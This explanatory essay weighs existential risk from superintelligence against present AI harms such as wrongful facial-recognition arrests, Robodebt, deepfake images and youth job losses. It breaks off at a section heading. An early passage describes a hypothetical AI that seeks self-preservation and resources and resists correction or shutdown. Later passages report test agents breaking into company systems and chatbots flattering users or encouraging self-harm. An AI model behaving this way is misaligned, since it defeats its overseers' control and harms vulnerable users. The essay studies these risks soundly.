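# Whether existential risk from artificial general intelligence should take priority over near-term AI harms

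## What is being compared, and what giving priority means

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers should take priority. Some worry most about a future system, far more capable than any person, that could end humanity or permanently cripple it, while others worry most about the harm existing systems already do through wrongful decisions, fraud, abuse imagery and lost work. The disagreement affects how foundations spend money, what researchers study and which laws legislators write.

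Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at least as well as people on most or all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Near-term harms are those that AI systems cause now or will cause within a few years without being superintelligent.

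As an example of a near-term harm, suppose a police force buys software that learned from past arrest records to forecast where crime will happen. If officers used to patrol one district more heavily than its crime rate warranted, the records overstate crime there. The software then sends officers back, they make more arrests, and those arrests enter the next round of data. People in the district are searched and arrested when they otherwise would not have been. Even quite a simple program can cause this.

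The usual example of existential harm is a longer chain of events, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out. Developers give a system an objective that fails to capture what they want, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Almost any objective is easier to reach if the system keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources, so it comes to pursue these aims too. It improves its own design, each improvement makes the next easier, and it soon far surpasses people. When the developers notice the fault and try to correct the system or switch it off, it resists, and by then it can anticipate whatever they try.

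Writers on both sides use the vocabulary loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found that people who warn of existential risk use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, while critics use "existential" to mean "long-term". They propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction. The wider definition also covers an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and a person could think those more likely than extinction.

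### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People usually describe the debate as one between near-term and long-term concerns. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that these labels mix four separate matters, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI system must be, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how large they are. "Near-term" usually refers to present systems with immediate, well-understood effects of any scale, while "long-term" suggests advanced systems with distant, speculative and enormous effects.

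Many problems fit neither bundle. Injustices that today's algorithms entrench could shape inequality for generations, so a present system can have distant effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone focus most of their research on roughly this area because they think others have neglected it. Present systems can also contribute to harm on an extreme scale. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than known chemical weapons.

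Some of the people who fear extinction now expect the danger soon, so "long-term" is a poor label for their concern. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Hubinger puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

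Confusing these matters has led capable people to misunderstand each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's case for an existential threat by citing survey data in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being over how important work on the risk was and how much anyone could usefully do at the time.

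### Three meanings of "more important"

Someone who calls one problem more important than another may mean that it is worse, that it deserves more money and labour in total, or that it deserves the next dollar or the next researcher. These rankings can differ. Mass immunisation of children is among the most effective global health programmes, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor may do more good elsewhere. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about it.

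Both examples come from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the work of an organisation that gives career advice. The framework, which the funder Coefficient Giving first created, is a way to estimate how much good one more unit of resources would do:

> good done per extra unit of resources = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase per extra unit)

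The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate quantities and leaves the good done per extra unit of resources, such as a dollar or a year of work. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* restates the formula for hours of research. Neglectedness matters because one more researcher is a much larger proportional increase in a field of ten than in a field of ten thousand.

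Applying the formula still requires value judgments. To compare extinction with illness, 80,000 Hours uses a scoring table that counts a 1% cut in the risk of extinction the same as a billion years of healthy life saved every year. It describes such trade-offs as extremely uncertain and very sensitive to a person's values, including how much weight they think future people should get. Scores also depend on how a problem is defined, since a narrow, well-chosen problem tends to score better than a broad one. Comparing the control of superintelligence with "near-term harms" as a whole sets a fairly specific problem against a collection that ranges from fraud to unemployment, and some problems in that collection would score far above its average.

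### How much the next worker adds

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed that in a field with many different problems, total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources. If *N* people work in the field, the benefit is *k* ln *N* plus a constant, where *k* measures how much benefit the field offers. The next person adds about *k*/*N*, which is a hundredth of *k* when 100 people are already working and a ten-thousandth when 10,000 are.

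The reasoning behind the rule assumes that the problems in a field range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many at each level, and that the harder ones are on average no more valuable than the easier ones. People tend to finish the easy problems first. Each level then takes ten times as much effort as the one before and yields about the same benefit, so every doubling of total effort brings roughly the same gain. Drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, though other causes may be at work. The number of new drugs has grown about linearly while the resources behind them grew exponentially.

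The logarithmic rule is only an approximation. Cotton-Barratt tested it on a toy model of a field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with people working on all of them at once. Returns after 1,000 units of effort were about a quarter of those after 200, whereas the rule predicts a fifth. The rule is least reliable at the very start and end of a field, and one empirical study he cites found something closer to a square-root law in young fields. That would matter here, because between the 100th worker and the 10,000th, the value of an extra person falls a hundredfold under the logarithmic rule but only tenfold under a square-root one. The rule also assumes that no single discovery is far more important than all the others, and the safety of superintelligence may well depend on one that is. In that case actual progress would come in a jump, although Cotton-Barratt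 argues that *expected* progress on a single problem of unknown difficulty is often roughly logarithmic too.

The three meanings of "more important" can rank the same two problems differently, as an invented example shows. Solving problem A completely would do 1,000 units of good and solving problem B would do 100, so A is ten times worse. Doubling the effort on A would solve 4% of it, worth 40 units, while doubling the effort on B would solve 10% of it, worth 10 units. Under the logarithmic rule, the best division of 1,000 researchers puts 800 on A and 200 on B, because an extra researcher would then do the same amount of good on either problem. If 900 already work on A and 100 on B, the next researcher would do 2.25 times as much good on B, even though B is the smaller problem and deserves less effort in total. If 500 work on each, the next researcher would do four times as much good on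 A. Whether either AI problem resembles A, and how far the present division of effort is from the best one, are empirical questions.

### The dispute from 2014 to 2026

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people could outmanoeuvre them wherever its goals conflicted with theirs, and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter on AI research that people from both camps were still willing to sign. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, dozens of AI experts, and Etzioni, who thought the press was giving a one-sided account of the dangers. The attached research agenda covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs, as well as the loss of control over a superintelligence.

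That became harder in 2023. In March the institute asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but Silicon Valley did not comply, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) later noted. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

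Critics objected to the statement at once. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw it as a diversion by the same people who had invested in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy, and an editorial in *Nature* argued similarly. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from near-term harms. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. The signatories had in any case ranked extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and had not compared it with the harms that Gebru and Kaltheuner had in mind.

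By October 2025 the demand had grown from priority to a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduces the new statement, whose signatories want the ban to hold until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

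The dispute intensified again in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents under test had broken into real companies' systems. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", as Franzen recounts. Hubinger gave his estimate in response, and days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies and governments to pace the development of the most advanced systems. Franzen himself fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than he fears the machines. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators on it. Branko Marcetic argued for attending to present damage in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026).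 In November Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school made the complaint quoted in the title of Mills's *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026).

On the other side, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, disputes the psychologist's reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the control of superintelligence, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligence with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. The same report quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who sees the biggest danger as a few owners controlling AI and, through it, what people read and hear. His worry is hard to classify as either existential risk or near-term harm, because the harm would be vast but wouldn't require superintelligence.

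*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) is an essay from the school that regards AI as a "normal technology", comparable in its effects with the industrial revolution. It treats warnings of extinction as sincere but mistaken, and as bad for safety. Yet it concedes that governments badly underinvest against catastrophes in general, and cites a 2019 estimate that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. One can evidently reject the warnings about superintelligence and still want governments to spend much more on rare disasters.

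### Three claims to test

One of the main claims in this debate is that existential risk from AGI deserves more attention than near-term harms. Its defenders often begin with the size of the catastrophe, but size alone shows only that the problem is worse than near-term harms. To show that the next researcher should work on it, they also need to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, how much further work could achieve, and how many people are already working on it.

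Diminishing returns give less support than one might expect to another view, that only a few specialists, mainly philosophers and mathematicians, should study the subject. Under the logarithmic rule, the value of an extra worker falls steadily as the field grows but never reaches zero, and it is still comparatively high in a field of a few dozen people. Someone who wants the field to stay small therefore has to argue that other people lack the skills to help, would do damage, or have something better to do.

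The remaining claim is that little can be done yet. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said he does not worry about advanced AI for "the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars." His reasoning was that nobody has set foot on the planet, so nobody can work productively on the problem. In the terms of the formula, he puts tractability close to zero. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, problems usually differ only modestly in tractability. Anyone who relies on tractability to outweigh a very large difference in scale must therefore hold that the rival problem is unusually easy, that returns depart sharply from the logarithmic rule, or that nobody has a feasible plan of attack. Ng makes the last claim, which can be checked against the work researchers have since done.

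## The case for putting near-term harms first

Advocates of putting near-term harms first can name people whom automated systems have already hurt. The strength of their argument depends on how many victims there are, how much they lose and whether anyone knows how to prevent the harm. The evidence is much better for some harms than for others, and it is weakest for lost work, which may affect the most people.

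### From a bank camera to a jail cell

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed a security-camera picture to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition software, which searches a large collection of photographs for similar faces, and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. Detectives compared the photographs by eye, thought the two people looked alike, and obtained warrants without checking where Williams had been. She spent six months in jail and lost her job.

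According to Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), facial recognition software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so a wrong match is usually a lookalike, and the resemblance then persuades officers and witnesses. At least seven wrongful arrests followed photo line-ups that placed the software's match among people who looked less like the suspect.

Yu and Wessler list 14 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States since 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. In September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The true number is probably higher, because a case becomes known only if someone discovers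 that police used the software, and the Maryland police did not tell the court they had relied on it. We can't calculate an error rate from these counts because they don't include the number of searches. Still, American police make millions of arrests a year, and wrongful arrests of this kind would be a small share of them even if the total were many times larger than 16.

### Debts, images and a death

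Automated decisions about public benefits have hurt far more people. From 2015 the Australian government used a computer program to find people it had overpaid. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who had studied on benefits for six months and then worked for six therefore appeared to have earned money all year, and had to disprove the resulting debt. The government seized the tax refund of Deanna Amato, a former student in Melbourne, over such a debt. She sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income could not prove she owed anything. The scheme, which Australians called Robodebt, had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Because it ran on simple arithmetic, a strict definition of AI would exclude it, and so remove one of the largest documented harms from the near-term side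 of the comparison.

Software for making fake sexual images is now easy enough for children to use. In October 2023 a boy in Aledo, Texas, copied a 14-year-old classmate's photograph from social media, used an AI program to make her appear naked, and circulated the result. Her family spent about nine months trying to get Snapchat to remove it, and succeeded only after a senator's office intervened. The picture humiliated her even though people knew it was fake, so labelling it as artificial would not have helped. Victims are hard to count because many never learn that an image exists and others have good reasons not to report it.

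The cause is harder to establish in deaths linked to chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with an invented character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that Character.AI had made its product addictive to children and had not protected her son when he wrote about suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

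Some research supports the mechanism the lawsuit described. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers gave several chatbots 368 emotionally loaded prompts. Their replies more often deepened attachment, for instance by agreeing with the user when disagreement was warranted, than kept a distance or referred the user to other people. Other researchers examined more than 35,000 conversation excerpts posted by users of the companion app Replika and found abuse and encouragement of self-harm. However, users chose which conversations to post, and neither study can show how many people were harmed by a chatbot and would otherwise have been well.

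### Young workers whom nobody hired

Job losses could be the largest near-term harm. The best current evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analysed the payroll records of American firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

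Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations while growing about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

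Employers opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of dismissals would have increased departures in the most exposed ones. The decline in employment is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where they use it more to help with their own work. These findings are consistent with firms giving AI the routine work that used to justify a junior post. But there is no equivalent of Williams or Amato here, because a rejected applicant cannot know whether the firm would have hired her without AI.

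Critics of the 2025 version had other explanations. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell 17.9 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was still 17.8 points after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on office work. Leaving out technology firms or adjusting for remote work also made little difference. However, Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the pattern.

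The pandemic explains part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so about 13 of the points lost only reversed the earlier gain. That gain was gone by late 2022, and exposed occupations kept falling further behind for more than three years afterwards.

Education is the most serious rival explanation. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference shrank from about 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms, it shrank from 19 points to 6, and the smaller difference was no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Alternatively, AI may hurt graduates in particular because it is good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect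 the economists want to measure.

The payroll sample may also not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, whose margin of error included zero. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the economists say they cannot yet establish how much of the divergence AI caused. Studies of young workers in the United States and Britain have found similar effects on hiring, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Starting a career in these occupations seems to have become harder, and AI is a plausible cause, though it could account for anything from a little to most of the gap.

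### What the incident counts measure

Two public databases try to cover all kinds of AI harm. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review submitted reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically gathers news stories in many languages. Its count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. Stanford HAI, which reports these figures, notes that the editors' records are more reliable but favour English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor now records nearly as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year, and most of that difference must come from how they collect them.

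Both counts depend on whether and when someone reports a harm. The AI Incident Database lists Williams's arrest under June 2021, when it happened. The OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026) is an entry for April 2026, after the ACLU publicised the case. An old injustice can therefore add to a rising trend. The number of people an entry covers also varies. Williams has her own entry in the AI Incident Database, while another covers at least eight people whom police wrongly arrested.

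More journalists now write about AI, and more people use it, so reported incidents could multiply even if each use is no more dangerous. A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey suggests how hard it is to interpret incident counts. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incident databases will also hardly ever include someone an employer turned down. They show that many kinds of harm happen but give little idea of the total.

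### What victims are owed

Defenders of near-term priority often say that arguing about totals misses what is wrong with these harms. The police wronged Williams, who has a claim against them no matter how many others suffered the same. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, writes in *Unmasking AI* (2023) about the "excoded", her word for people harmed by algorithmic systems. For her, existential danger includes what already threatens their lives and livelihoods, such as a system that denies someone medical care.

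Müller and Spielkamp make a philosophical argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. They object to weighing rights violations against a small probability of an enormous loss. In their view, people's dignity cannot be added up, and a benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. Ranking outcomes by expected value, meaning each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is therefore not neutral, because it assumes this view is wrong.

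One reply is that a certain harm can be smaller than an uncertain one. A one-in-a-hundred chance that police wrongly jail 10,000 people is worse, on average, than the certainty that they jail 16. Naming victims can also distort judgement. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that strangers will send money to save one sick girl, but few will care if hospitals decline without a sales tax and slightly more patients die. Those patients are just as real, though nobody can say in advance who they will be. The same problem arises among near-term harms, since a campaign built on named victims will tend to overlook the young people who were never hired.

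Müller and Spielkamp could answer that an injustice is more than a bad outcome, and that the state should correct its own wrongs before it guards against misfortune. That seems right for the Maryland police, who have a duty to Williams that they cannot fulfill by funding research on superintelligence. But a foundation that never wronged her has to choose among many people it could help, and those whom an AI catastrophe would kill also have a right to life. The argument from justice is therefore strongest when applied to those who cause or permit a harm, and gives uninvolved donors much less guidance on where to direct their money.

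### Known causes and remedies

Near-term harms can also be worked on now. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, all AI researchers and one a vice president at Google, argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that rigorous studies have documented present harms and that others have proposed solutions, whereas the unknowns multiply the further ahead one tries to plan.

The cause of an AI harm can sometimes be located precisely, as the arrest of Angela Lipps shows. In 2025 police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the photograph on a fraudster's fake identity card through facial recognition software, which suggested Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. Detectives in neighbouring Fargo wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also checked pictures of the fraudster from bank cameras. They sought a warrant, and Lipps spent nearly six months in custody before bank records helped clear her.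 Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned unrelated probation violations. Her lawsuit alleges that a West Fargo investigator saw the same match and declined to seek a warrant, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. If so, both police forces had the same match, and the harm came from how Fargo police used it.

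That suggests a remedy. Under the settlement of an earlier case, Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. Anyone can check whether officers obey such a rule. Yet Lipps went to jail even though North Dakota's policies already barred officers from relying exclusively on a match, according to the complaint cited in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

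Technical remedies have had a similarly mixed history. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. A year later, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the programs again and found that the companies had greatly reduced their errors. Few problems in AI have been measured so clearly before and after a fix. But police use a different kind of program, one that matches faces, and better accuracy does not stop an officer from trusting a match to someone who only looks like the suspect.

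Knowing how to fix a problem does not always make more work on it valuable. If everyone knows what police should do but the police don't do it, another researcher will add little, while another civil rights lawyer might add a great deal. The argument gives stronger support to the claim that near-term work can succeed than to the claim that every kind of near-term work needs more people.

### Someone to hold responsible

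After the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause in March 2023, Gebru published a reply with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell. They wrote that present harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and they thought talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from those people. If a company chose to release a harmful product, a court or a regulator can make it pay, and other companies will be more careful as a result.

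In practice that often fails. Fargo's police chief admitted errors in March 2026, but Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reported that the force would not apologise to Lipps, and by September she had to sue. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, partly because of a facial recognition match. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reported that a judge dismissed her suit. Such failures may even strengthen the case for near-term work, since they show where more legal effort could help.

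However, existential risk also has identifiable responsible parties in the companies trying to build superintelligence. A court can at least partly compensate a victim of wrongful arrest, but no court would exist after human extinction. Liability is therefore much more useful against near-term harms, while addressing extinction risk requires rules that apply beforehand. This is a reason to use different tools for the two problems, but it doesn't settle which should come first.

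### Whether neglect compounds

Some harms grow if nobody deals with them. Biased arrest records produce more biased arrests, as in the earlier example of crime-forecasting software. A wrongful detention leads to other losses, and Williams is still trying to recover five years after her arrest. Missing a first job may have similar effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers did best in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. If firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people will gain that knowledge, and those firms may later lack the experienced staff whom AI helps most. This last step is an inference, because ChatGPT came out less than four years ago. Müller and Spielkamp go further and suggest that violations of rights could erode democracy until societies cannot deal with larger threats.

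If a harm compounds, that is a reason to act on it early, and how fast it compounds matters. Philip Oreopoulos and his co-authors found in 2012 that Canadian graduates who entered the labour market in a recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the loss faded over roughly ten years. That harm is serious but temporary. If AI permanently closes off entry-level jobs, earlier recessions are a poor guide, and the harm could grow with each year's graduates. A self-reinforcing loop in policing or a permanent loss of skills would deserve more urgency than harms that fade by themselves, and advocates of putting near-term harms first would have a stronger case if they separated the two kinds.

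### The critics' programme, and what the law already covers

The critics also propose remedies. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell asked for laws that make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected, including the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies, to help decide how the technology develops. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat promises of superhuman AI and warnings of extinction as the same hype. They urge readers to ask what a product automates, how it was tested and who profits, and they look to organised labour to resist bad uses. Mitchell and her co-authors argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people rises as they give agents more control.

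Müller and Spielkamp want public bodies to assess how a system affects fundamental rights, with the people affected taking part. AlgorithmWatch does such work itself. It examined chatbots before regional elections in Germany and found that safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise local candidates. Most of this programme would make sense to someone who rejected the critics' view of superintelligence, and Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously too.

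How much the next worker could add to this programme depends on what already exists. Fraud was a crime before AI, and police forces and banks spend money fighting it. People who dispute a benefit decision can usually appeal to a tribunal or court, although Robodebt ran for four years before Amato's case. Since May 2025, US federal law has prohibited publishing intimate images, including artificial ones, without consent. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. A California law passed the same year requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions forbid police to use facial recognition at all, but protection varies by place, and Williams went to jail in Maryland for crimes committed while she was at home in Oklahoma.

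Young people who cannot find a first job have the least protection. Employers can legally advertise fewer junior posts. Labour ministries and training schemes exist, but unemployment insurance in the United States generally requires past earnings, which people who have never had a job lack.

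## How much is at stake in an existential catastrophe

Superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone, so the case for giving its risks priority depends on the size of the possible loss. Some writers measure that loss mainly by the people who would never exist. Others count only people alive today and still conclude that governments should spend far more on prevention. These calculations start from different premises, so a reader can reject one and still accept the other.

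### The people who would never exist

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because extinction would also rule out every later generation, perhaps for a billion years. He seems to have been right about other people's views. In a survey cited in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and 77% when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

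In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people the future could hold. He supposed that ten billion people could live around an average star, and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. Every second of delay in settling them then means losing more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. On his figures, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

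Ten years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the same argument counting only lives on Earth. If a billion people at a time live here for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ further lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom concluded that, as a rule of thumb, altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He called this rule "maxipok" and did not think it overrode every other moral aim.

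The multiplication assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same regardless of when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Bostrom also gave reasons that don't need these assumptions. The philosopher Robert Adams saw human history as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and extinction would end it. People may also have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. Toby Ord develops this idea in *The Precipice* (2020) alongside the argument from the size of the future. Such reasons may persuade more people than the arithmetic, but they don't establish how much a small cut in risk is worth compared with preventing a wrongful arrest today.

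### Strong longtermism and the source of its numbers

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a more demanding version, in which the far-future effects of our actions matter more than anything else about them. They argue that the expected number of future lives is vast and that people today can predictably improve the far future, for instance by preventing extinction or influencing a superintelligence's values. They add that if some options have far better effects than all others, require little personal sacrifice and break no serious moral constraint, a person ought to choose one of them.

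According to Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, even a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives a century, yields 10¹⁴ expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill raise the estimate to at least 10²⁴ to allow for the possibility that people settle space or create conscious digital minds. They think spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 2.2 million. Every $100 spent would save around 200 million lives on average, whereas the best charities that help people now save one life for about $4,000.

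Almost all of this advantage comes from the larger estimate of future lives. With 10¹⁴ lives instead of 10²⁴, the same programme saves one life for about $5,500, which is slightly worse than the charities. Anyone who thinks humanity has a better than 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years will get a lower cost per life. But the claim that preventing extinction is *millions* of times better than other good works depends on space settlement or digital minds.

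Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future generations is too extreme to guide a democratic government. If the loss of those generations outweighs nearly everything else, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, whose residents would live permanently apart from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not keep such a government in office. Shulman and Thornley therefore looked for a case for reducing the risk that doesn't require anyone to care about future people.

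### Counting only people alive today

Government agencies put a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Agencies in the United States estimate it from what people say they would pay, what they spend on safety equipment, and the extra wages they demand for dangerous work.

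The same method gives large figures for extinction. The United States has about 340 million people, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points in everyone's risk of death is worth:

> 340 million people × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

That is 340,000 lives on average, and more than a tenth of the country's yearly output. It counts no foreigners and no future generations.

Shulman and Thornley made a more cautious version of this calculation. They considered a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, and assumed it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. An American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the programme would save 181,500 American lives on average. They valued each life at only $7 million and discounted the benefit by 7%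 a year, as if all of it came at the end of the decade. The benefit was still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive.

The argument depends on the programme reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to picture a very large set of worlds that fit the available evidence. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, and think 1 in 200 is a better estimate. Both figures are judgements about plausibility, since nobody has measured the programme's effect. Most of the money would go to biosecurity, with AI receiving up to $10 billion. On their cautious valuation, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

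A programme passes a cost-benefit test when its benefits exceed its costs. Many measures against near-term harms would also pass, so the test can show that a government spends too little on preventing catastrophes without showing that catastrophes should take priority for additional spending.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

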